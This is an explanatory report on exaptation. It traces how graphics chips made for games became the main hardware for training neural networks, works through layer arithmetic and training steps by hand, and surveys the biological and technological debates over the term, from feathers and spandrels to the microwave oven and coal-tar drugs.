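# Exaptation of technical components, from gaming graphics processors to deep learning

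## What graphics chips do and what training a neural network needs

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video game graphics, and most buyers were gamers. Later GPUs became the main chips for training artificial intelligence, which has no obvious connection to drawing pictures.

Biologists call a feature an exaptation when it now serves a purpose for which natural selection did not shape it. Students of innovation have borrowed the term for technology, and the GPU is one of their favourite examples. The example alone does not settle what counts as exaptation when a technology has designers, who can look ahead in a way that natural selection cannot. It also leaves open how common exaptation is among inventions, whether the GPU is really a case of it or only looks like one, and whether anyone could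 have foreseen the shift to deep learning or could foresee the next such shift.

In this report, a component is any part of a technical system that people can take out and use in another system. A GPU is a component, and so is a warehouse with a heavy-duty power connection, a video game, or the plan of a neural network. A component's function is what it does that its users want, as opposed to its other effects. For example, an AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), about as much as a microwave oven, and nearly all of that power ends up as heat. Warming the room is an effect of the chip, and would become a function only if somebody installed the chip for that purpose.

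Nvidia, the leading designer of GPUs, now earns most of its revenue from data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, data centers brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue. Everything else the company sells brought in about $8.2 billion, according to Blackwood (2026) in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*. A year earlier, gaming alone brought in $4.3 billion and data centers $51.2 billion, a ratio of about one to twelve, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*. These sales figures are an imperfect guide to training because data-center revenue also covers chips that run finished models, and Nvidia does not report the two uses separately.

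Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the hardware behind AI, counted 85 notable models trained on Nvidia's A100 and 68 on its V100, both GPUs. The TPU v3, which Google designed for neural networks from the start, came third with 44. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* covers a wider sample, the models most downloaded from the company's site as of early May 2026. It found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models. For at least 40% of the top models it found no sign of any hardware, so Nvidia accounts for most of the cases in which anything is known.

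The chips in those data centers are no longer the ones that gamers buy. They differ greatly from the gaming cards that trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose contest win in 2012 turned many researchers towards GPUs. They are still called GPUs, "named for the graphics chips they descend from", as Epoch AI puts it.

### How a CPU and a GPU divide the work

An ordinary computer also has a central processing unit, or CPU, which runs the operating system and most programs. Both chips do arithmetic, but their designers made them for different kinds of work.

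In much everyday computing, each step needs the result of the one before. A program that calculates a tax bill needs the income before it can pick the tax band, and the band before it can apply the rate. Extra processors can't speed up steps that must run in order, so CPU designers try to make each step as fast as possible. They give much of the chip to caches, small stores of memory that keep recently used data nearby, and to flow control, the circuits that determine which instruction runs next.

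A common high-definition screen has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a little over two million colored dots. A game that redraws the screen 60 times a second has to calculate about 124 million pixel colors a second. For each pixel, the GPU runs a shader, a small program that determines the color from the shape of the surface, its material and the light falling on it.

The simplest lighting rule shows what such a program does. Three numbers describe the direction in which a surface faces, say 0.6, 0 and 0.8. Three more describe the direction of the lamp, say 0, 0.6 and 0.8. The shader multiplies the numbers in pairs and adds up the results:

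(0.6 × 0) + (0 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.64

The pixel therefore gets 64% of the light it would get if the surface faced the lamp squarely. Each pixel after it needs the same calculation with slightly different numbers, and none of these calculations depends on a neighboring pixel's result.

Real shaders do more than this. In lecture slides on GPU design, Black-Schaffer gives the example of the shader that draws water in the game *Half-Life 2*. It looks up colors in stored images, does some complicated mathematics and calls other functions, but it contains no loops. At the time of the slides, shaders had only recently become able to repeat a step an open-ended number of times. They were short programs that followed a predictable sequence of steps and ran over and over on different data.

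A player does not care how long any one pixel takes, as long as all two million are ready for the next frame, about 17 thousandths of a second later. Engineers describe this as a choice between latency, the time one task takes from start to finish, and throughput, the amount of work finished in a given period. *GPU = a throughput-oriented architecture*, a page from a KTH university course, compares the choice to moving water through a system that an engineer can design either to get the water from one end to the other sooner or to deliver more of it in the same time.

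A CPU is designed for low latency, whereas a GPU is designed for high throughput. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to programming its GPUs, a CPU runs a few tens of threads (sequences of instructions) at once, each as fast as it can, while a GPU runs thousands, each more slowly. GPU designers use more of the transistors for arithmetic and fewer for caches and flow control. This works because the chip can run one group of threads while another waits for data from memory.

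A GPU's arithmetic units need a steady supply of numbers, so it also needs high memory bandwidth, the ability to move a lot of data to and from memory every second. Real-time graphics required both a large amount of arithmetic and high memory bandwidth from the beginning, according to *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*. Nvidia says a GPU offers much more of both than a CPU with a similar price and power budget.

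GPUs are better than CPUs only for some kinds of work. A handout from Oregon State University (2025) assigns regular work to the GPU and irregular work to the CPU, such as programs that branch unpredictably or follow tangled data structures. Black-Schaffer's slides give four answers, from "Yes!" to "No", to the question of whether GPUs can do non-graphics tasks. The discouraging answers are that some algorithms run slower on a GPU than on a CPU, and that others need more precision, memory or coordination between threads than the chip offers. A job suits a GPU if a programmer can cut it into thousands of similar pieces that rarely have to wait for one another.

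### One layer of a neural network, worked by hand

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it. The input might be the brightness of each dot in a photograph, and the output a score for how likely the photograph is to show a cat. In between, the numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number, called a weight, and adds up the products. The basic unit is simple enough that the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) presents linear regression, a statistical method for fitting a straight line to data, as a neural network.

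Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs. The inputs are 2, 4 and 1. The weights for the first output are 3, 1 and −2, and the weights for the second are −1, 2 and 5.

First output: (3 × 2) + (1 × 4) + (−2 × 1) = 8

Second output: (−1 × 2) + (2 × 4) + (5 × 1) = 11

Mathematicians call a rectangular table of numbers a matrix. If the weights go into a matrix with one row for each output, the two sums above are what they mean by multiplying a matrix by a column of numbers:

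$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 1 & -2\\ -1 & 2 & 5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\ 4\\ 1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}8\\ 11\end{pmatrix}$$

In practice nobody feeds a network one example at a time. Suppose a second example has the inputs 1, 0 and 3. It goes in as a second column, and the weights stay as they were:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 1 & -2\\ -1 & 2 & 5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 4 & 0\\ 1 & 3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}8 & -3\\ 11 & 14\end{pmatrix}$$

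Each of the four numbers on the right is a separate sum, so four people could work them out at the same time without talking to each other. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, and a batch of 1,000 examples requires ten million such sums, each with 10,000 products.

Most layers then apply a simple operation to each output. A common choice is to replace negative numbers with zero, so the −3 above becomes 0 and the other three numbers stay the same. A deep network needs a step of this kind because multiplying by one matrix and then another gives the same result as multiplying by a single combined matrix. Without this step, a hundred layers could do no more than one. It takes only one operation per output, while the weighted sum took thousands.

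A network's architecture is the plan of which calculations it makes and how they connect. The tiny layer has the architecture "three inputs, two outputs, every input connected to every output, negatives become zero". The six weights are not part of the architecture, so two networks with the same architecture can behave quite differently if their weights differ. Chip engineers also use the word for the layout of a processor. Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer, which Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes as a sequence of matrix multiplications with small steps in between that act on each number separately. Most of a transformer's arithmetic therefore resembles the hand-worked layer's, but with far larger matrices and many repetitions.

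### Training as repeated correction

A new network starts with roughly random weights, so its outputs are useless. To train it, developers run examples through it, compare its outputs with the right answers, and change every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat these steps as many times as their budget and data allow.

The tiny layer can take one such step. Suppose the right answers for the first example were 7 and 11. The second output is correct and the first is too high by 1. The weights behind the first output do not share the blame equally, because each of them multiplied a different input. Raising the first weight by 1 would raise the output by 2, raising the second would raise it by 4, and raising the third would raise it by 1. The correction follows those proportions, scaled down by a small factor, here one hundredth. The weights 3, 1 and −2 become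 2.98, 0.96 and −2.01, and the layer tries again:

(2.98 × 2) + (0.96 × 4) + (−2.01 × 1) = 7.79

The error has shrunk from 1 to 0.79. A larger correction would have removed it, but the same weights also have to work for every other example. Even this small step moved the second example's first sum from −3 to −3.05, whether or not that helped. Training resolves such conflicts by taking many small steps over many examples.

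The correction is a matrix multiplication too. The errors, 1 and 0, form a column, the inputs form a row, and their product has one entry for each weight:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 4 & 1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2 & 4 & 1\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

A network with several layers needs one more multiplication. The inputs to this layer were the outputs of an earlier one, whose weights also need correcting, so the error has to be passed back. Multiplying the errors by the same table of weights, with its rows and columns swapped, gives 3, 1 and −2, the amounts by which the error would change for each unit of change in the three inputs. Researchers call this procedure backpropagation. A training step thus takes three matrix multiplications of similar size for each layer, one to get the outputs, one to get the corrections and one to pass the error back.

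That makes training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, easy to count. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers with a decimal point. Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two FLOP. The tiny layer has six weights, so one example takes 12 FLOP on the way forward and about 36 for a full training step. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per example.

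For a language model, an example in this sense is one fragment of text, about as long as a short word. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on ten trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The largest models need over 10²⁵, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. This total is easily confused with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures a chip's speed. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations per second would take about 317 years to perform 10²⁵. Training the model in three months would require nearly 1,300 such chips, all running at full speed the whole time.

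## Exaptation in evolutionary biology

How well GPUs train neural networks is not evidence of what their engineers built them for. Biologists studying a wing or a skull must likewise distinguish its present use from its origin. In *Exaptation*, the palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982) coined the term "exaptation" to mark this distinction. They began by criticizing an older word.

### Two meanings of "adaptation"

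Biologists were using "adaptation" in two ways. George Williams, in an influential 1966 book, reserved the word for features that natural selection had built for the job they now do. Walter Bock applied it to any feature that helps an organism survive and reproduce, whatever its history. The two definitions usually covered the same features, so the difference was easy to miss.

Bock and Williams would disagree about sutures, the seams between the bony plates of a young mammal's skull. Sutures have not yet fused at birth, which helps the head fit through the birth canal, and some naturalists had praised them as a beautiful adaptation for that purpose. Darwin pointed out in 1859 that young birds and reptiles also have sutures, although they only have to get out of a broken egg. He inferred that sutures come from the way skulls grow, and that mammals later took advantage of them. Sutures are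 an adaptation for birth under Bock's definition but not under Williams's, and Williams had no other name for them.

Gould and Vrba proposed "exaptation" for such features: ones that evolved for some other use, or for no use at all, and that a later organism co-opted for their present role. They also wanted a neutral word, "aptation", for every useful feature regardless of its past. Their scheme has three rows:

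| How the feature arose | Name for the feature | Name for what it does |
|---|---|---|
| Selection shaped it for its present use | Adaptation | Function |
| Selection shaped it for a different use | Exaptation | Effect |
| It arose without direct selection for any use | Exaptation | Effect |

The last column follows Williams, who used the word "function" only for what selection had built a feature to do. By this rule, easing birth is an effect of skull sutures, not a function. Later writers often ignore the rule and speak of an exaptation's new function.

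### Feathers, step by step

Most features with a long history combine adaptation and exaptation. Gould and Vrba showed this with feathers, drawing on other palaeontologists' ideas about *Archaeopteryx*, then the earliest known bird. It was fully feathered, but its skeleton suggested that it was capable of only the simplest flight.

In Gould and Vrba's account, feathers first evolved to keep an ancestor of birds warm. They were later an exaptation for catching insects. Selection then enlarged the feathers on the arms and arranged them in a pattern that caught insects better, which was a new adaptation. Those large arm feathers were in turn an exaptation for flight, and further changes to the skeleton, feathers and muscle control were adaptations for flying.

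The African black heron stands in shallow water and spreads its wings forward into a canopy, and the shade helps it see fish. Its wings seem no different from those of close relatives that do not hunt this way, so the wing is an exaptation for casting shade. But the posture appears to have a genetic basis, and Gould and Vrba count it as an adaptation for fishing.

Gould and Vrba (1982) call the changes that follow a co-option secondary adaptations. They expect most exaptations to acquire some, because a co-opted structure will rarely be perfect for its new role. The amount of change varies widely. A forelimb needed extensive remodeling to become a bat's wing, as Wagner (2020) notes, whereas some enzymes that break down one antibiotic can already break down others with no genetic change.

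Gould and Vrba offered the feather story only to illustrate their terms, without vouching for it. They said that a small, running, feathered dinosaur ancestral to birds would settle part of it. According to Thanukos (2009), in *How the Adaptation Got its Start*, palaeontologists have since found many feathered dinosaurs that could not fly. These fossils suggest that feathers evolved long before birds, which makes them an exaptation for flight. Their earlier uses are less certain. Insulation is still a candidate for the first, and researchers have suggested that later, more specialized feathers sheltered eggs, attracted mates or improved traction when a flapping animal ran up a slope. Thanukos does not list catching insects among the uses.

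Biologists already had a word for those early feathers, "preadaptation". They needed the idea to answer St. George Mivart, who objected in 1871 that natural selection could not explain the first stages of a useful structure. Five percent of a wing, for example, is too little for flight. The standard answer is that the first stages served some other function. Gould and Vrba accepted this answer but rejected the word, because it suggests that feathers evolved in preparation for flight. The word also contradicts the strict definition of an adaptation as a feature that selection built for its present use, since no feature can be an adaptation for a use that does not exist yet. They suggested "preaptation" for a feature that could later become an exaptation but has not done so.

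### Spandrels

Gould and Vrba wrote that a tidier name for preadaptation would have been a small contribution, and that they would not have published their paper if every exaptation had begun as an adaptation for something else. They cared more about useful features that had started out with no use.

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) uses the architecture of St. Mark's in Venice to illustrate features that arise as by-products. The central dome rests on rounded arches, which leave four tapering triangular spaces where they meet. The paper calls these spaces spandrels. Any dome mounted on four such arches will have them, whether or not the builder wants to decorate them. In St. Mark's, each spandrel holds a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man below him pouring water into the narrowing corner. The pictures fit so well that a visitor could take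 them for the reason the spandrels exist.

Gould and Lewontin argued that their colleagues divided an organism into parts, assumed that each part was for something, and replaced each failed explanation of its purpose with another. One of their examples was a museum label which suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to help itself get up. They accepted that this was possible, but pointed out that the legs are shrunken versions of longer ones in its ancestors, and that the shrinkage may be a side effect of growth in the head and hind legs. Researchers can test that idea by comparing how body parts scale with one another.

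Critics later objected that the triangles in St. Mark's are not true spandrels and are adaptations anyway. Gould (1997) answered in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* that he and Lewontin had based the comparison on the number of the spaces and their roughly triangular shape, both of which follow inevitably from the design of the building.

By-products are harder to identify in animals. Female spotted hyenas have an enlarged clitoris and a false scrotum, which observers can barely tell from the male organs, and hyenas inspect each other's genitals when they greet. The hyena expert Hans Kruuk concluded that the female organs had evolved for this greeting. Gould and Vrba suggested that they were instead a by-product of high levels of androgens, the male sex hormones, which also made females large and dominant. Measurements published in 1979 fitted this idea. Male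 and female spotted hyenas had similar androgen levels, while in the two related species tested, females had much lower levels than males and lacked the unusual organs.

Gould and Vrba admitted that selection might instead have favored the organs for their use in the greeting and raised hormone levels to produce them, with size and dominance as by-products. The measurements show that the traits are linked, but not which of them selection favored.

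Biologists still propose new spandrels. *Why did the human brain size evolve* (2025) describes a mathematical model in which the human brain expanded as a by-product of selection on ovarian follicles, the structures where eggs mature.

### Whether the word separates anything

The best-known objection to the term "exaptation" is that it applies to every adaptation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1995, in a passage that Live Science's *Exaptation* quotes, that every adaptation developed from earlier structures with "some other use or no use at all". If so, biologists gain nothing from having a separate term.

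The biologist Greg Mayer developed the point in *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (Mayer, 2015), on the website of his colleague Jerry Coyne. His example is the penguin's flipper, which evolved from a dinosaur's front leg by way of a wing used for flight. As the wing became a flipper, its bones became solid, flattened and knife-edged, and each change improved diving. Mayer calls such a history "sequential adaptation". He thinks that people who call the flipper an exaptation treat it as a single object without a past, but he accepts "preadaptation" as a term for the earlier wing.

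The two sides would give almost the same account of the penguin. Gould and Vrba would class the knife-edged bones as secondary adaptations and apply "exaptation" only to what the flying wing could already do underwater. Their distinction concerns a particular feature and a particular use. Biologists can still ask which parts of a wing selection shaped for flying and which were there before, even though every wing descends from something else.

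The sharper disagreement is over by-products. Mayer complains that the word "exaptation" suggests non-adaptive processes where there is only a series of adaptations. Gould and Vrba intended that suggestion, because a series of adaptations cannot account for a feature that began with no use. Pievani and Serrelli (2011), in *Exaptation in human evolution*, make the same reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who held that exaptations always trace back to adaptations. They accept this for features that changed function but not for spandrels, which began as by-products. How much the word adds therefore depends partly on how many useful features began as by-products, which is an empirical question.

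Pievani and Serrelli are more concerned with a practical objection, that nobody can tell an exaptation from an adaptation in a real animal. They reply with two studies from 2007, one of which examined the wavy boundary between the hard enamel and the softer dentine in primate teeth. Computer models showed that the waves reduce stress and stop the layers from sliding apart, so they seemed likely to be an adaptation for heavy chewing. If they were, they should be most pronounced in the molars and in species with a powerful bite. The scant available data supported neither prediction, and the researchers proposed that the waves come from the way tissue folds as a tooth grows.

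The other study looked at two wrist bones that fuse early in life in more than 95% of African apes and humans, but in only about 7% of Asian apes, and then only in adults. The researchers still thought that the fusion was an adaptation for knuckle-walking and that humans have kept it as an exaptation for a stable wrist. They said that a fossil knuckle-walker without the fusion would count against this explanation. Neither study is conclusive, but in both the researchers derived predictions that could fail, and the predictions about the teeth did fail. The practical objection is therefore too strong as a general claim.

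The dispute is partly about where biologists should start when explaining a trait. Dennett accepted that by-products exist, but wanted biologists to test every adaptive explanation before concluding that a trait is one. In *The Evolution of Exaptation, and How Exaptation Survived Dennett’s Criticism*, Pievani and Sanguettoli (2020) argue that biologists should ask from the outset how the trait arose and whether it has a function at all.

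Some supporters of the term "exaptation" have made Dennett's objection to it easier to argue. Gould himself wrote in 2002 that quirky shifts of function "might almost be equated with evolutionary change itself". Pievani and Serrelli warn that if "exaptation" covers every novelty, biologists might as well drop it. Dennett's objection succeeds against that broad usage but not against the narrower one.

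### How often biologists use the word

In 2013 Larson, Stephens and colleagues, in *Exapting Exaptation*, checked whether biologists had taken up the term. They searched the Web of Science, a database of academic articles, for evolutionary biology papers from 1993 to 2012. For each year they counted the articles that used "exaptation" or a related form for every 100 that used "adaptation" or a related form. Use was sporadic until 1997 and then declined relative to "adaptation". The decline is statistically significant (p = 0.015), but a straight line accounts for only 36% of the variation in the yearly figures.

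Larson and colleagues blame the lack of a definition that separates exaptation from adaptation. Most traits are under several selective pressures at once, and the balance among them shifts gradually, so there is often no specific moment when a trait's function changes. Larson and colleagues would reserve "exaptation" for deliberate changes of use.

Counting uses of the word "exaptation" understates how widely biologists use the idea. Pievani and Serrelli found that "preadaptation" was still the more common term, so many biologists were discussing changes of function under the older name. They also found that "exaptation" had succeeded most in genetics and molecular biology, where researchers can identify which stretch of DNA took on a new role. A search limited to evolutionary biology may miss some of that work. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* (2012) describes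 exaptation as part of normal "textbook" biology.

### Measuring the potential for exaptation

Individual cases like feathers cannot show how common exaptation is. In *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, Barve and Wagner (2013) studied metabolism, the network of chemical reactions that turns food into the molecules of a cell, because they could count potential exaptations in it. Quanta Magazine (2013) described the study as perhaps the first attempt to identify potential exaptations comprehensively.

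Biochemists know of more than 5,000 metabolic reactions, and any one organism uses only a fraction of them. Barve and Wagner started with the reaction network of the bacterium *E. coli* and used a computer to make a long series of random changes to it. The only condition was that a cell with the network could still live on glucose, which they tested by calculating whether the network could make all 63 of *E. coli*'s essential building blocks with glucose as its only source of carbon. The resulting network met this condition but was otherwise random.

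They produced 500 of these networks and tested each on 49 other foods. Although the procedure had never required it, 96% could live on at least one of them. The average was 4.86 extra foods, and 37.4% of the networks could use six or more. Each of these abilities is a potential exaptation, a by-product of living on glucose that would become valuable if that other food were the only one available. The paper's summary gives a maximum of 44 other foods, far above the average.

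Barve and Wagner then repeated the procedure for the other 49 foods, using another 24,500 networks. Networks selected to live on acetate could use the most extra foods, 9.75 on average, while those selected to live on deoxyadenosine could use only 0.1. Networks with more reactions had more potential for exaptation. *The potential for non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations in central carbon metabolism* (Hosseini and Wagner, 2016) later examined the same question for the core reactions of carbon metabolism.

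Barve and Wagner assumed that every food could enter their simulated cells. A real cell might have fewer of these hidden abilities because it lacks the right transport proteins. Similar abilities do appear in laboratory experiments, however. When researchers evolved the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* to grow better on the sugar xylose, the new strains could also use arabinose, a sugar their ancestors could not use. Barve and Wagner's figures measure how many unused abilities a metabolism is likely to contain, but don't estimate how many traits in living organisms began this way.

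Complex metabolic abilities can also evolve through a series of useful steps, rather than begin as by-products. *Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion* (2016) reports this for *E. coli*, using computer models, the history of bacterial genomes and laboratory evolution. A reaction that is useful in one environment becomes a stepping stone to a more complex ability in another. The paper presents this as an alternative to non-adaptive origins. But a reaction that selection favored for one food, and that later helps a cell live on another, is still an exaptation by Gould and Vrba's definition.

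## Exaptation applied to technology, and how to tell it from other kinds of change

A change of function is easier to prove in technology than in biology, because researchers can often ask the engineer or read the company's files, while biologists have to infer from fossils what an early feather did. The classic example of exaptation in technology is the microwave oven.

The magnetron is a vacuum tube that generates microwaves. Engineers developed it for radar, which sends out microwaves and detects those that bounce back from ships or aircraft. In 1945 Spencer, an engineer at the American company Raytheon, found that a magnetron had melted a candy bar in his pocket and realized that the tube could cook food. Raytheon modified the magnetron for cooking and introduced the first microwave oven in 1947.

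Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio (2017), in *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving*, use the story to show how the usual order of design can be reversed. Designers normally start with a function and look for something that can perform it, but here the tube existed before the idea of cooking with microwaves. The unmodified radar tube melted the chocolate, so heating food was at first only an effect of the magnetron. It became a function when Raytheon sold ovens for that purpose, and Raytheon's modifications were secondary adaptations.

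### What moves from one use to another

Scholars who borrowed the idea from biology applied it to different things. *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (Levinthal, 1998) treats the application of an existing technology to a new domain as the critical event. Levinthal called this speciation, the biologists' word for the origin of a new species, and used it to reconcile the view that technology changes gradually with the view that it changes in leaps. The technology itself barely changes when it enters the new market, but buyers there judge it by different criteria, so the development that follows can look like a leap.

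A technology can enter a new market without changing its function, as when a pump used in mines is later used on ships. *Pre-adaptation, exaptation and technology speciation* (Dew, 2007) quotes a narrower definition of exaptation from the economic historian Joel Mokyr, in which people select a technique for one trait and it later succeeds because of another trait that it happens to have. The magnetron meets this definition because radar engineers used it to produce microwaves that bounce off aircraft, and it later succeeded in kitchens because microwaves also heat food.

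Mokyr's *Innovation and Selection in Evolutionary Models of Technology* (1997) is about techniques rather than objects, and it defines a technique as a set of instructions for producing something. One of his examples is weaving with a flying shuttle, a device that carries the thread across a loom. The shuttle is no more "the artifact" in this technique than the loom, the cords or the finished cloth. Other techniques, such as washing one's hands before eating, involve hardly any artifacts.

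In 2004, Dew, Sarasvathy and Venkataraman published an article on what exaptation means for economics. Larson and colleagues cite it as evidence that the term had succeeded in the history of technology after failing to catch on in evolutionary biology.

Knowledge can also acquire a new use. Gino Cattani studied Corning, an American glassmaker that developed optical fiber, the thin strands of glass that carry phone calls and data as light. Corning had built up part of the knowledge it needed without anticipating this use. *Preadaptation, Firm Heterogeneity, and Technological Performance* (Cattani, 2005) attributes some companies' better performance in fiber optics between 1970 and 1995 to their already having relevant skills from other work and making more use of them in the new field.

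Cattani called such knowledge "pre-adapted". Dew objected, as Gould and Vrba had, that the word suggests foresight. He borrowed a distinction from the biologist Sydney Brenner, who called the rubbish people keep "junk" and the rubbish they throw away "garbage". A research laboratory keeps many unused results, and nobody can tell at the time which of them will prove valuable. Dew therefore preferred "exaptation", a label that people apply only after a result has proved valuable.

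Cattani had also questioned whether it was useful to establish what a feature was originally for. Dew replied that Cattani's own history of Corning did this well. The two later worked with some of the same ideas from different directions. *Toward an Evolutionary Theory of Shadow Options* (Andriani and Cattani, 2024) studies Corning again, examining how unnoticed possibilities in its photosensitive glass became real business options.

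*Modular exaptation* (Andriani and Carignani, 2014) shifted attention to modules, the separable parts of a product. It distinguishes three possible results of co-opting an existing technology. The technology may create a new market niche, as the magnetron did, enter an existing niche, or change how a product works inside without changing what the product does. Customers might never notice the third kind of change. *Exaptation and Beyond* (Andriani, Brun and colleagues, 2020) adds that some apparent differences between biological and technological exaptation disappear at the level of modules. In both domains, a part can change its function while selection acts on the whole organism or product.

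### A century of coal tar

Judging how important exaptation is compared with other sources of new technology takes more than one case like the magnetron. In *Exploring the dynamics of novelty production through exaptation*, Andriani and Kaminska (2020) traced about a hundred years of innovation based on coal tar, a residue left when nineteenth-century companies made lamp gas from coal. They examined eight major innovations, mostly in medicine, and asked whether each had started from a known need, a scientific theory or an unexpected effect of an existing material. An unexpected effect was the main source of about half of them.

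That proportion is not an estimate of how often exaptation happens in general, since Andriani and Kaminska chose coal tar partly because they already knew of several accidental discoveries involving it. The individual cases are more informative, though some are stronger than others.

The first antidepressant, iproniazid, is a strong case of exaptation because doctors could prescribe an existing tuberculosis drug for depression without changing the molecule. Chemists had made hydrazine from aniline, a component of coal tar, in 1876, and Germany used it in rocket fuel during the Second World War. After the war, drug companies experimented with the leftover stock, noticed that it acted against tuberculosis, and developed two drugs from it. One of these was iproniazid, which also made patients euphoric in clinical trials in 1952.

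Mauve, the first artificial dye produced industrially, is a weaker case. In 1856 William Perkin, an 18-year-old student, was trying to make the malaria drug quinine from aniline. He failed, but obtained a strong purple substance that stayed bright on silk despite light and washing. He founded a company to sell it, and within two decades hundreds of companies had produced more than 2,000 artificial dyes. Andriani and Kaminska call this an exaptation of aniline. But the dye was a new compound that Perkin had made from aniline, not aniline itself. Because that compound was an unwanted product of a failed experiment, mauve is more like a spandrel.

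Carbolic acid, another component of coal tar, raises a different problem. The surgeon Joseph Lister read in 1864 that the town of Carlisle had used it on sewage, where it removed the smell and killed parasites that infested cattle. He tried it on wounds, and it became the basis of antiseptic surgery. The move from sewage to surgery was a large change of setting, but the acid killed small organisms in both.

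### Intention or demand

Larson and colleagues think "exaptation" works better for technology than for biology because inventors have some foresight. A trait under several selective pressures may have no single original function, but an engineer usually has an aim and can state it. Memory foam, for example, began as safety padding for aircraft.

Written records do not always establish whether a change was exaptation. Historians long held that Lister read Louis Pasteur's work on germs in 1865 and then looked for something to kill them. In the Glasgow archives, Andriani and Kaminska found Lister's ward books, which show that he first used carbolic acid on December 8, 1864. They conclude that he almost certainly started using it before reading Pasteur.

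Their evidence about chlorpromazine, the first antipsychotic drug, is less consistent. The French company Rhône-Poulenc supplied it to a surgeon who wanted to strengthen anesthetics. Andriani and Kaminska say that the company's internal notes don't mention psychiatric uses, and take this as proof that the discovery was unintended. But a footnote in the same article reports that internal notes from 1951 and 1952 did mention such uses, although the company failed to see their importance. A company can therefore know about a use without aiming for it.

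Larson and colleagues propose calling a change an exaptation only if somebody deliberately and unambiguously gives a thing a new function. Everything that results from blind selection would be adaptation, in culture as well as in nature. Under this definition, the Trinidadian steel drum would be an exaptation, because carnival performers made it out of 55-gallon oil containers. So would the unusual coat colors that breeders have selected in domestic pigs. A leftover piece of grammar that gradually acquires a new meaning without any speaker planning it would not be an exaptation.

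This rule gives clear answers but creates a serious problem for biologists. Feathers would no longer count as an exaptation for flight, since no one decided to fly with them. Larson and colleagues acknowledge the irony of requiring foresight for exaptation, a term meant to avoid any suggestion of it.

By contrast, Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio leave intention out of their criterion, partly because it is notoriously hard to measure, and ask whether a new use has created or changed a market. In biology, a co-opted feature has to improve the organism's chances of surviving and reproducing, and they treat market demand as the economic equivalent. They illustrate the difficulty of measuring intention with five imaginary cases about cake pans and the frisbee. The middle column below gives their verdicts, and the right-hand column gives the verdicts under Larson and colleagues' rule.

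| Case | New demand? | Deliberate new function? |
|---|---|---|
| A designer imagines using a cake pan as a flying toy | No | Only as an idea |
| Children throw cake pans at each other | Uncertain | Yes, if they mean them to fly like frisbees |
| A seller offers unmodified cake pans as flying discs, and customers buy them | Yes | Yes |
| A designer turns the cake pan into a frisbee but never sells it | No | Yes |
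| A company sells the frisbee and creates a new niche in the toy market | Yes | Yes |

The two criteria conflict most clearly in the case of the unsold frisbee. Its designer has deliberately given the pan's shape a new function, but nobody has bought it. The children are a harder case, because they might have thrown snowballs or rugby balls in the same way. The criteria can also conflict in the other direction, as when a whole population of speakers adopts an old piece of grammar for a new purpose that nobody planned. Users have then selected it, but no one has reassigned it.

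Demand is the more useful criterion for studying technology's effects, because an idea that stays in a notebook has no effect outside it. But "demand" should include use without a sale. Otherwise, the steel drum would not have counted as exaptation until somebody sold one.

### Four kinds of change that resemble exaptation

Gradual improvement makes a component better at what it already does. A faster radar magnetron, for example, would still be used for radar. Memory foam is harder to classify, because the foam in a mattress and the padding in an aircraft both cushion a body. Andriani and Kaminska, following the economist Brian Arthur, distinguish a device's functionality, which is the general effect it produces, from its function, which is the purpose for which somebody uses it. Memory foam kept its functionality and acquired a new group of customers, so it is better described as Levinthal's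 speciation, although Larson and colleagues include it among their examples of exaptation.

Serendipity is the luck of finding something valuable while looking for something else. It describes how a person discovers a use, while exaptation is a change in a component's function. Spencer's candy bar involved both. One of Larson's co-authors saw exaptation without serendipity in France in the 1960s, where farmers had replaced their horses with tractors and used the discarded horseshoes to fasten gates. *The Emergence of Novel Product Uses*, a study of how customers turn IKEA furniture into other things, likewise disputes the common view that people find new uses by starting with a product and stumbling on something it can do.

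X-rays are a hard case because they involved the discovery of the rays themselves as well as a new use for equipment. Wilhelm Röntgen noticed an unexplained glow at a distance from his apparatus, and then that the rays passed through some tissues more easily than others. Within months people had a working technology, although the rays were so mysterious that he named them "X". The exaptation, if there was one, was of the electrical tube that produced the rays. Physicists had used it for experiments, and doctors now used it to see bones.

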